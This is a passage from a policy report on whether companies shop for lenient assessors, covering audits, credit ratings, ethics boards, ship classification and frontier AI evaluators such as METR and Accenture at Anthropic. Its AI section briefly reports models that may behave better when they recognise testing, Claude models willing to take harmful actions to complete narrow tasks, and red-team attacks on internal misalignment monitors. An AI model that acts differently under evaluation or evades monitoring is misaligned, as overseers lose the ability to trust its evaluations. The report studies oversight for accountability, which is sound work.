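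Investors may also get the information too late. In ESMA's example, one agency gives an initial review of a bond on 15 March and another rates it on 25 May. The first agency then has until 30 June to add the bond to its list, which it publishes on the first Wednesday of July. Someone who bought the bond in May would learn of the earlier review more than a month later. ESMA first proposed a faster timetable, but agencies objected that they couldn't easily tell whether a rival had rated the same bond.

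The list doesn't include the preliminary rating. Some of the 14 respondents to the consultation suggested adding it, but ESMA left its template unchanged. An investor can find out that an agency looked at a bond but not what the agency thought of it. That might be enough if investors assumed the worst about every missing rating, as they do in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, but investors in that model know that the agency was contacted before they decide what to pay.

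If no agency rates the bond, none has to list it. One respondent argued that investors would benefit from knowing about a possible disagreement between an issuer and an agency, but ESMA thought investors might misinterpret the information.

An investor who wants to check a single bond still has to search every agency's list, although ESMA has made the lists easier to find and compare. Several respondents thought monitoring rivals' ratings cost too much for the expected benefit. Another pointed out that shopping depends partly on how issuers behave, and the guidelines don't bind them.

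The duty to disclose initial reviews and preliminary ratings is still in force. In January 2026, for example, EthiFinance Ratings listed its latest cases in *Regulatory Disclosures about Initial reviews or preliminary ratings* (2026). The duty's effect on shopping is unknown. In 2015, ESMA said it was too soon to assess the EU's 2013 measures on competition and conflicts of interest among agencies, according to a notice on the website of MNB, Hungary's central bank. In 2022, ESMA was still settling what agencies had to disclose.

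### The American plan for unused ratings

The SEC's *Credit Ratings Disclosure* (2009) proposed requiring any company that used a rating to sell a bond to the public to disclose, in its registration documents, every preliminary rating it had obtained from other agencies and any final rating it had obtained but not used. Investors would have found this information in the documents for the bond they were considering, without having to search agencies' lists.

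The SEC wanted to define a preliminary rating broadly enough to include a range of possible ratings, a spoken hint, and even an opinion on a deal's structure before its loans had been chosen. A company would have had to disclose a preliminary rating even if it had since changed the bond. This would have stopped companies from avoiding disclosure by making a small change and calling the result a new product, but it would also have required disclosure from companies that had properly fixed a weakness.

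The proposal exempted preliminary ratings from the agency that gave the final rating, because the SEC feared that disclosure would discourage useful discussion between the agency and its client. A bank could therefore have persuaded an agency to raise a poor preliminary rating to AAA without disclosing anything. Evidence from CDOs suggests that this kind of catering to clients was a large part of the problem.

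The SEC also worried that companies would find a substitute for preliminary ratings. It asked whether they might avoid approaching small or new agencies, since even a first conversation could produce a rating they would have to disclose. The duty, which was meant to stop companies from misusing competition among agencies, might then have protected the largest agencies from competition.

The SEC never adopted the proposal. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act removed a rule that had protected the main agencies from liability for ratings in registration documents, and the agencies responded by refusing to let companies include their ratings. That probably made it impractical to require companies to include more of them. The proposal is therefore an example of how a regulator might write such a duty, but not evidence of whether it would work.

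### Ethics boards for medical research

Before researchers in the United States can test a new drug or medical device on people, an ethics board must approve the study. These institutional review boards are often part of a university or hospital, but some are independent companies that charge for their reviews. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department reported hearing of "a few situations" in which companies or researchers, unhappy with one board, had switched to another without telling it about the first. She recommended requiring them to tell the new board about the earlier one.

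In *Institutional Review Boards* (2002), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took up the idea by asking the public whether it should write a rule and what the rule should contain. Its questions show how hard this would have been.

One difficulty was deciding what counted as an unfavourable review. A board can reject a study, approve it with conditions, ask for major changes or call for another review. If only rejections counted, a company could withdraw its application after reading the board's objections and have nothing to disclose.

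It was also unclear who should have to report. A large trial may use the same plan at many hospitals, each with its own researchers and board. If one board rejects the plan, researchers at another hospital may know about the rejection even though they never applied to that board. The FDA asked whether those researchers should have to tell their own board.

The FDA also saw that disclosure might lead boards to reject studies wrongly. A board that knew a famous university's board had rejected a study might reject it too, to be safe, even if the first board had made a mistake. Passing on the first board's reasons and details of its members' expertise could remedy this, but would mean more work for the boards. Enforcement would also be difficult. The inspector general had recommended telling only the next board about an earlier review, so the FDA could hardly know if someone had concealed one.

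In *Institutional Review Boards* (2006), the FDA ended its work on a rule about shopping for review boards, concluding that shopping either did not occur or was not serious enough to justify one. Most of the 55 comments it had received came from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not think it a significant problem. Many worried about extra work and delays. The federal office that oversees research on human subjects also had no reason to believe that shopping happened with any regularity.

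The cost of a new reporting system was a reasonable concern, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring than the FDA made it sound. The inspector general had complained that the second board did not know about the first, so asking boards how often they had seen this happen was unlikely to reveal many cases. The FDA was also poorly placed to look for cases itself because, by its own account, it had never compiled a comprehensive list of the boards that reviewed the studies it regulated (FDA, 2009).

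### The sham study

Three years after the FDA dropped the idea, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, showed how much a company could gain by choosing its board. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the GAO invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a product for use inside women's bodies after surgery. The GAO sent a plan for testing the product on people to three independent boards.

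One board approved the study unanimously after asking for little more than a simpler consent form. Its minutes called the device "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board did not check this, although the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. It also did not ask to see the animal studies mentioned in the plan.

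The other two boards raised more questions than the investigators could answer. An employee of one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the riskiest thing he had ever seen there. ProPublica identified the board that approved it as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast said it had been mistaken and was reforming every aspect of its reviews.

Like the fake hip in Europe, a sham study cannot show how often real companies shop. Three boards are also a very small sample, and GAO picked them because their initial paperwork was less burdensome than that of others, though a company looking for an easy review might well choose the same way. The board that approved the sham study was a mainstream one. It had approved trials for major drug companies, and more than 70 research organisations had named it in their registrations with the health department.

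GAO withdrew the study from the two strict boards after their first objections. A real company could have done the same, and if companies had to disclose only formal rejections, the lenient board might have had no warning. If they had to disclose objections and withdrawals, the lenient board would have learned that others saw serious problems, which even a careless board might have found hard to ignore.

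GAO also set up a fake ethics board, with invented officials and a mailbox but no office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" One real company sent it a plan for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others inquired. The companies may have wanted a fast board rather than a lenient one, but they would have had trouble distinguishing between them.

The health department had approved the fake company's registration, which named the fake board. The department had three employees for about 300 board registrations and 300 applications like the company's each month, and it did not check whether the information was true. A disclosure duty would have done little when nobody checked that the companies and boards existed. More than a decade later, GAO was still calling for better federal oversight in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

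### Ship classification

A ship needs a certificate from a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for hulls and machinery and sends surveyors to inspect them. Insurers and governments rely on these certificates. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, and an owner facing an expensive repair may be tempted to look for one that won't insist on it. People in shipping call this class hopping.

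The danger became notorious in December 1999, when the *Erika*, an ageing oil tanker, broke in two off Brittany. The ship had moved the year before from the French classification society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA, and French courts later convicted RINA over the oil spill. The leading societies already had an agreement on how to transfer ships, but even when a new society knows a ship's history, it may not inspect the ship well enough.

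The EU then tightened its rules for classification societies. Under the current law, Regulation 391/2009, when a ship changes societies, the old society must promptly give the new one the ship's complete history. It must point out any overdue inspections, any overdue repairs it has ordered, and any limits it has put on how the ship may operate.

The new society may not issue certificates until the owner has completed the overdue inspections and repairs. The repairs must meet the old society's specifications, so the owner can't escape them by finding a more lenient surveyor. The new society must also tell the old one when and where each item was dealt with. The societies must agree on special precautions for ships at least 15 years old.

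If a surveyor orders a ship's owner to replace corroded steel by June, and the owner changes classification society in August without doing the work, the new society receives the order. It must make sure the work is done before it issues new certificates, so the owner gains nothing on that repair by switching. Under the Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, a second notified body that knows another refused to certify a device may still certify it if satisfied with the device.

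The rule is less effective when the owner switches societies early. If the owner leaves in April, before the repair is overdue, the new society will know about the repair, but the ban on issuing certificates doesn't apply. An owner who expects a strict inspection next year can also leave before the surveyor finds anything. The EU law binds only the societies that the EU recognises, so an owner could go to an unrecognised one, although port inspectors in Europe consider a society's record when deciding which ships to inspect.

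It is hard to say how much class hopping the rules have prevented. After the *Erika*, the EU also stepped up port inspections and phased out single-hulled tankers faster, so safer ships alone would not show that the transfer rules worked. The main argument for the rules is that they remove a specific benefit of switching.

### Building materials after Grenfell

In 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in London through cladding panels with a plastic core, killing 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products behaved in fires.

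Arconic, which made the panels, sold them either riveted flat or folded into box-like "cassettes", and the cassettes performed far worse in a 2004 fire test. Arconic didn't give this result to the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, which in 2008 issued a certificate covering the panels. The certifier didn't know about the most important test, so it could get this wrong without being lenient.

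Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, failed a large fire test in early 2014. It passed a second test at the same laboratory a few months later, after adding fire-resistant boards to the test rig. The published description of the test did not mention the boards. Celotex did not need a different laboratory, because it could change what was tested and how it described the result.

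The inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator take over certifying building products. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator the full testing history of any product it certified, and tell it about anything else that might affect the product's performance. This requirement would have covered both Arconic's bad result and Celotex's first test.

Customers would get less information than the regulator. The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the test results that support their fire safety claims to anyone who asks. A failed test doesn't support such a claim, so an architect could receive every document the law required and still not learn about the failure. The regulator would have the full history and would have to use it on the architect's behalf.

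In February 2025 the UK government accepted the inquiry's findings and promised to act on all 58 recommendations, though it accepted some only in principle. The same day, it published plans to reform the regulation of construction products. But it did not want the regulator to test and certify products itself, because it thought this would create a new conflict of interest. If private certifiers keep that work, they will need the full testing history too, and manufacturers will still have a reason to look for one that interprets it leniently.

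The recommendation also leaves the reporting to manufacturers. Arconic concealed a test result that it could have disclosed voluntarily. A legal duty to disclose would make the consequences of being caught more serious, but the regulator could enforce honest reporting more easily if laboratories also had to report their tests to it.

### Which features seem to matter?

| Case | What triggers a report | Who reports | Who sees it | What the next assessor must do |
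|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts, US | Any change of auditor | The company, with a letter from the old auditor | Everyone | Ask the old auditor about the change |
| Credit ratings, EU | A preliminary rating, once another agency has rated the bond or issuer | The agency that gave it | Everyone, often after the sale | Nothing |
| Credit ratings, US (not adopted) | Use of a rating to sell a bond to the public | The company selling the bond | Investors, before they buy | Nothing |
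| Medical research, US (dropped) | An earlier board's review | The company or researcher | The next board | Undecided |
| Ships, EU | Any change of society | The old society | The new society | Withhold certificates until overdue inspections and repairs are complete |
| Building materials, UK (recommended) | Certification of a product | The manufacturer | The regulator | Not specified |

No one has measured the effects of these duties well, so we can't just copy the one that worked best. The ship rules look strongest because they leave an owner with the least to gain from switching assessors. They combine three features that the other cases have only in part.

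The previous assessor reports its own findings, so the disclosure doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. The auditor's letter serves a similar purpose in the United States. A duty that falls only on the assessed company is weaker, as the FDA recognised when it asked how it would detect a concealed review. Assessors can't be trusted completely either, since they don't want to frighten off future clients, but one that has already lost a client has less reason to protect that client.

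The new society also has to act on the information. An American auditor must ask its predecessor about disagreements with the client but may then take the client anyway, and shopping has continued. European rating agencies don't have to respond to one another's preliminary ratings. Requiring a response could let one assessor's mistake block a client everywhere. The ship rules limit this risk by requiring the owner to complete specific repairs, not by requiring the new society to accept the old one's overall judgement. Specific fixes are easier to define for corroded steel than for a dispute over whether a risk is acceptable.

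Finally, the change that triggers disclosure is hard to hide. A listed company always needs an auditor and a trading ship normally needs a classification society, so a change leaves an obvious gap in the record unless someone explains it. A preliminary rating or an ethics board's first objections are much easier to keep informal. A new product is harder still to monitor, because its maker has no existing assessor to leave and can collect opinions quietly, then start the official record with whichever assessor it likes best.

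Even the ship rules do little to stop classification societies from catering to shipowners. If a society quietly drops its demand for a repair because it wants to keep the owner's business, there is no transfer or overdue repair to report.

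## Are AI developers already choosing lenient evaluators?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have replaced an evaluator after a bad result, though one that did so quietly would leave little evidence. In the best-documented relationship, Anthropic gave METR more access after METR repeatedly criticised its risk reports. But developers still decide who evaluates them and on what terms, and METR admits that its need for good relations has affected its work.

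### How developers engage evaluators now

An outside evaluation of a frontier model usually happens because the developer agrees to give an evaluator access, or because it commissions and pays for the work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that either way the developer largely decides who the evaluators are, what they examine and what the public learns. They work for evaluation organisations and so have a stake in changing this, but the companies' own announcements mostly support their account.

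METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since March 2023. For 12 of them, METR worked in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download. METR says it can also evaluate a model after release without the developer's help, but it lists no closed model that it evaluated this way.

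In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises to public and political pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made Anthropic's promise in an essay that named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models.

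In an essay, Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the essay and objects that Anthropic could revoke at will any authority METR has over it.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Two days after Gyges published that objection, Anthropic announced a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models are aligned. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should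 report their findings.

Anthropic chose its own assessor, Accenture, and is paying it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said, in the same announcement, that pooled or government funding would be better.

The two companies also do business together. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group built around Claude and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies adopt the models it will now evaluate, and it could lose sales if it found Claude unsafe.

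The evaluation fees are small for a firm of Accenture's size. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of around $70 billion. This is far below the 10 or 15 per cent that raises concern in other professions. But Faculty is a much smaller business, and the people who write the findings may care more about its largest contracts than about Accenture's total revenue.

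In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed expertise and independence as qualities the company wants in an evaluator. It explains that independent evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits the financial part of this description better than Accenture does. The announcement also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as a third evaluator, and mentions early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

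### Who may publish

An evaluator's freedom to publish limits what a developer can gain by choosing it. If the evaluator can publish a bad result without the developer's consent, the developer has to choose carefully at the start, rather than hiring anyone, waiting to see what they find, and suppressing the result if it is bad.

The terms have changed quickly during 2026:

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | What it can see | Who controls publication |
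|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers, February to March | METR takes no fee | Internal models and non-public information | Companies could redact or leave silently, but had no right to approve the joint report |
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | METR takes no fee | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR inside Anthropic, announced in October | METR takes no fee | Access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
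| Accenture inside Anthropic, announced in September | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | No standards yet |

The October announcement removed the veto for METR's embedded team. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff can publish their conclusions about Claude's safety and that Anthropic cannot block them. However, Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

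That power mattered almost at once. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had shown METR extensive internal data for the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

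This reason is believable, because a competitor would want details of how a company speeds up its research. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

But the reader still can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A lenient evaluator could have reached a milder conclusion from the same evidence, and outsiders would have had trouble telling which evaluator was right. Redaction can therefore protect a lenient evaluator's reputation even when the company has a good reason to redact.

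Kalkar and colleagues think disputes over publishing already threaten the independence of embedded evaluation. They also complain that Anthropic has promised only enough access to "meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves the company to decide how much is enough.

### Anthropic kept inviting a critic

A company that shopped for lenient evaluators would presumably stop inviting an evaluator that kept finding fault. Anthropic has had many chances to stop inviting METR.

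In October 2025 Anthropic released a trial report on the risk that its deployed models might act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released METR's independent review alongside the report.

METR's next review, published in March 2026, covered a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR found several places where the reasoning was weak. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the tests of whether the model was aligned, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said its confidence came partly from the model having already been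 in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic revised the report, and METR reviewed both versions. METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on its review of the original. This works a little like a duty to disclose a first failure, since Anthropic could improve its report but couldn't hide the original criticism.

METR continued to work with Anthropic. According to its list of publications, METR reported two weeks later on a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. It reviewed another Anthropic risk report in May and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes plans for METR to review two incidents in which Claude models had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow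 task.

METR's criticism didn't become milder over the year. Jurkovic and colleagues called the August risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic let them publish this in October, after announcing that METR's staff would work in its offices.

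OpenAI has also let critics test its defences. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for spotting misaligned behaviour and had found several new vulnerabilities.

This is reasonably good evidence against the simplest kind of shopping, at least at Anthropic. But in every one of these reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the reasoning and still accepted that the risk from the models was low. Anthropic has not yet had to decide whether to keep an evaluator that publicly judged one of its models too dangerous to release. Criticism of a company's argument is awkward, but it doesn't delay a product if the evaluator thinks the conclusion is probably right. Such a review may even help the company, because people give more weight to praise from a known critic.

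### Pressure to stay on good terms

However, developers may have kept working with METR because it was gentler than it would otherwise have been. Some of the evidence for this comes from METR itself.

In the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any company could leave without explanation at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked where the exercise was heading could have withdrawn without the published report mentioning it, so outsiders can't rule out that a fifth company originally took part.

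METR says that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment.

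Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. The decision to avoid comparisons seems like a bigger loss. A customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards. A company that expected to come last would have a strong reason to improve, but also to leave the pilot, which is presumably why METR avoided comparisons.

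All this falls short of the catering documented in credit ratings, where researchers could measure how far the agencies had departed from their own models. Nobody has shown that METR changed a conclusion to please a developer, but this would be hard to show because AI evaluation has no agreed model to depart from. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. If competent evaluators could honestly describe the same risk as either "low" or "uncertain", an evaluator would break no rule by choosing "low" because it is more favourable to the developer.

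Some critics are concerned about evaluators' social ties to AI companies as well as about access. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that METR might have to recuse itself if it were held to the standards that apply to financial auditors.

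Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examines the funding behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. An evaluator that takes no fees from developers may still have a conflict of interest if its donors own shares in those developers. Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

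These ties are a good reason to ask for more than METR's word, but not all of them encourage leniency. Many people in this circle give money to AI safety because they think AI might kill everyone, and they are unlikely to want an evaluator that falsely reassures the public. METR also has less to fear from losing a developer's cooperation than a small commercial auditor would. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its August funding update, so the loss wouldn't bankrupt it. But it would lose the chance to study that developer's unreleased models, which is what much of the money is for.

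A developer can also change evaluators without dismissing anyone. Accenture's work at Anthropic will include alignment assessments, the subject on which METR has been most critical. If Anthropic came to rely on Accenture for these assessments and on METR for other questions, both contracts would continue and neither evaluator would have a refusal to disclose. There is no sign that this has happened. But having several evaluators work on the same question could also make shopping harder, if they all published their findings and the public could compare them.

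### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers have already used private retries on Chatbot Arena, an outside site that let them do so. The site ranks models by popularity, and a high rank is valuable publicity. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few developers could test many variants of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. In the most extreme case, Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

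The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models under different names. The copies received different scores, with other models ranked between them. A developer who tries repeatedly could therefore get a higher score by luck.

Suppose all 27 variants were equally good, but chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score would be about 20 points above the variants' true level. A developer with only one attempt would expect no gain from chance.

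The leaderboard's operator replied that it published scores only for models that developers released to the public. If it also scored the released model on fresh votes, most of the 20 points gained by luck would disappear. Developers would still benefit from learning which variant voters really preferred, and could use the private tests to tune their models to voters' tastes. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, though the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

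In the Llama 4 case, Meta also submitted a different version from the one it released. It advertised the second-place rank of an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it.

None of this involved a lenient evaluator, because the voters didn't know which model they were judging. Developers were also trying to look capable rather than safe, and a popularity contest is very different from a safety review. But the case shows that at least one frontier developer made heavy use of unpublished attempts when the rules allowed them. In a safety test, good intentions might restrain a company more than they did here, but a pass mark would also give it more to gain from such attempts.

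### Hiring algorithms in New York

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law on employers' use of software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. If the software substantially replaces human judgement, the employer must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and post a summary of the results. The summary shows how often the software favours people of each sex and ethnic group. The law sets no pass mark, but a large gap between groups could help someone bring a discrimination suit.

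In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18, or just under 5 per cent. Thirteen employers had posted the notice that tells applicants about the software.

The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might use it but decide that a human makes the real decision, and in either case no duty applies. It may also have had an audit done, disliked the result and kept it private. The employer's website looks the same to an applicant in every case, which is why the researchers called it null compliance. We therefore can't tell from the figure how many employers shopped for an auditor or hid a bad audit.

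It does show that a disclosure duty is much weaker when the company decides whether the duty applies to it. Enforcement didn't make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

The employers in these studies mostly buy software from other companies, and few are nearly as well known as a frontier AI developer. People would notice if OpenAI published no assessments, but they might not notice if it commissioned three and published two.

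### Audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent auditor check every year whether they meet their duties under the act, such as assessing the risks their services create. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as it does for its financial accounts. But it must publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information, and explain what it will do about any recommendations.

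The auditor's overall opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. Because a platform is due for an audit every year, it can't simply withhold a bad one, and anyone can see who the auditor was. This makes changes of auditor much easier to find than they would be among frontier developers.

The public reports alone can't show whether a platform that switched auditors after a negative opinion was looking for a more lenient auditor. An auditor must give a negative overall opinion if the platform has failed even one of the duties checked, so a negative opinion doesn't mean that the auditor was unusually strict. A platform might also switch because its auditor wants to sell it consulting work, which the act forbids the auditor to do while it is auditing the platform.

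Researchers could apply Lennox's method for company accounts to the auditors' opinions on each duty. But with only a couple of dozen platforms and a few years of audits, one or two unusual companies could determine the result.

### Why a hidden failure would leave no trace

Suppose a frontier developer reads a critical draft from evaluator A, ends the engagement and publishes a milder assessment from evaluator B. If A's contract is confidential, nobody outside the three organisations would know, because A couldn't speak out without breaching the contract and might also want more work from the developer.

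An outsider could look for gaps in an evaluator's record as a sign of evaluator shopping, but gaps have many causes. METR's list of evaluations goes from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 straight to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, although OpenAI released other models in between. OpenAI took part in METR's risk pilot during those months, so the two were still working together. METR may have had too few staff to evaluate every release.

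The lack of a documented case should therefore change our minds only a little. Suppose we initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that some frontier developer had dropped an evaluator for being too strict, and a 10 per cent chance that such a case would become public. Having seen no public case, we should lower our estimate to about 47 per cent.

A developer is probably more likely to be exposed for shutting out METR after a harsh review than for shutting out a less prominent evaluator, because journalists and researchers follow METR's work closely. A small firm that tested one model under a confidential contract doesn't have the protection of that attention, and many more such firms are about to enter the market.

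## What do AI laws and agreements say about choosing an evaluator and reporting failure?

Most AI laws and agreements let the developer choose its evaluator, and none of the main ones clearly requires a frontier developer to disclose that it ended an evaluation early. Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory disclosure. From 2028, the largest developers must publish an outside audit every year, whatever the result. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to report when they refuse certification, but this covers few AI systems and no frontier models. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, but face no penalty if they don't.

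### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The companies that provide these systems mostly assess their own compliance. Article 43 provides for assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor, mainly for biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. Even providers of biometric systems may assess themselves if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. AI built into a medical device goes through the assessment for medical devices.

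A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of those designated for the work, unless its system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions. For those systems, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body, so the provider can't shop around.

Under Annex VII, the provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. The medical device directives required a similar declaration. Such declarations are usually meant to prevent parallel applications, though read literally, the one in Annex VII would also stop a provider from taking a refused application to a second body. Even then, a provider could edit its documents after a refusal and call the result a new application. Unlike the MDR, the annex doesn't require providers to disclose past refusals or withdrawals.

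Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that refuses a certificate must give the provider detailed reasons. Article 45 also requires it to inform its national supervisor and the other notified bodies. The public doesn't learn of the refusal. If the provider withdraws before the decision, there is no refusal to report, which was also the weakness of the medical device directives. Article 45 also requires bodies that assess the same types of system to share relevant information about negative results. A conscientious body might pass on a serious fault it found before a withdrawal, but the article doesn't clearly require this.

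Annex VII is stricter when a system fails because of its training data, since the provider must then retrain it before applying for a new assessment. This resembles the EU's rule on overdue ship repairs, except that a second notified body can decide for itself whether the retraining was good enough.

These rules will have little effect for some time. In 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply that August. The requirements will now apply to biometric and other stand-alone systems from December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

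### Frontier models in Europe

The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which doesn't involve notified bodies or certificates. The developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply.

Developers that sign the safety part of the code agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models, and the developers choose the evaluators. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Whether it finds one may depend on the terms it offers. If a developer allows three days for the work and insists on strict confidentiality, good evaluators may well decline.

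The developer must send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report should include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why the developer chose those evaluators. An unfavorable evaluation should reach the regulator even if the public sees only a summary. But if the developer stops working with an evaluator after reading a draft, there may be no evaluation report to include. The developer also helps write the confidentiality agreement that limits what it can share.

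Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this to investigate systemic risks, or when the information a developer has provided isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

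A developer cannot shop for a lenient evaluator in an Article 92 evaluation, because it can neither choose nor dismiss the evaluator. However, these evaluations are occasional investigations, and most models may never face one. They could still discourage shopping if the AI Office sometimes retested models that had received mild reports, because a developer would gain less from a lenient evaluator if a stricter one might follow.

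### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The frontier laws of California and New York have no equivalent requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The governor signed the Illinois law in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

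The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether they have met this requirement and the Act's related ones.

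The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have relevant expertise, but it doesn't need a licence or the state's approval. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". The rule would clearly bar an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it would bar Accenture, which sells services built around Claude, from auditing Anthropic.

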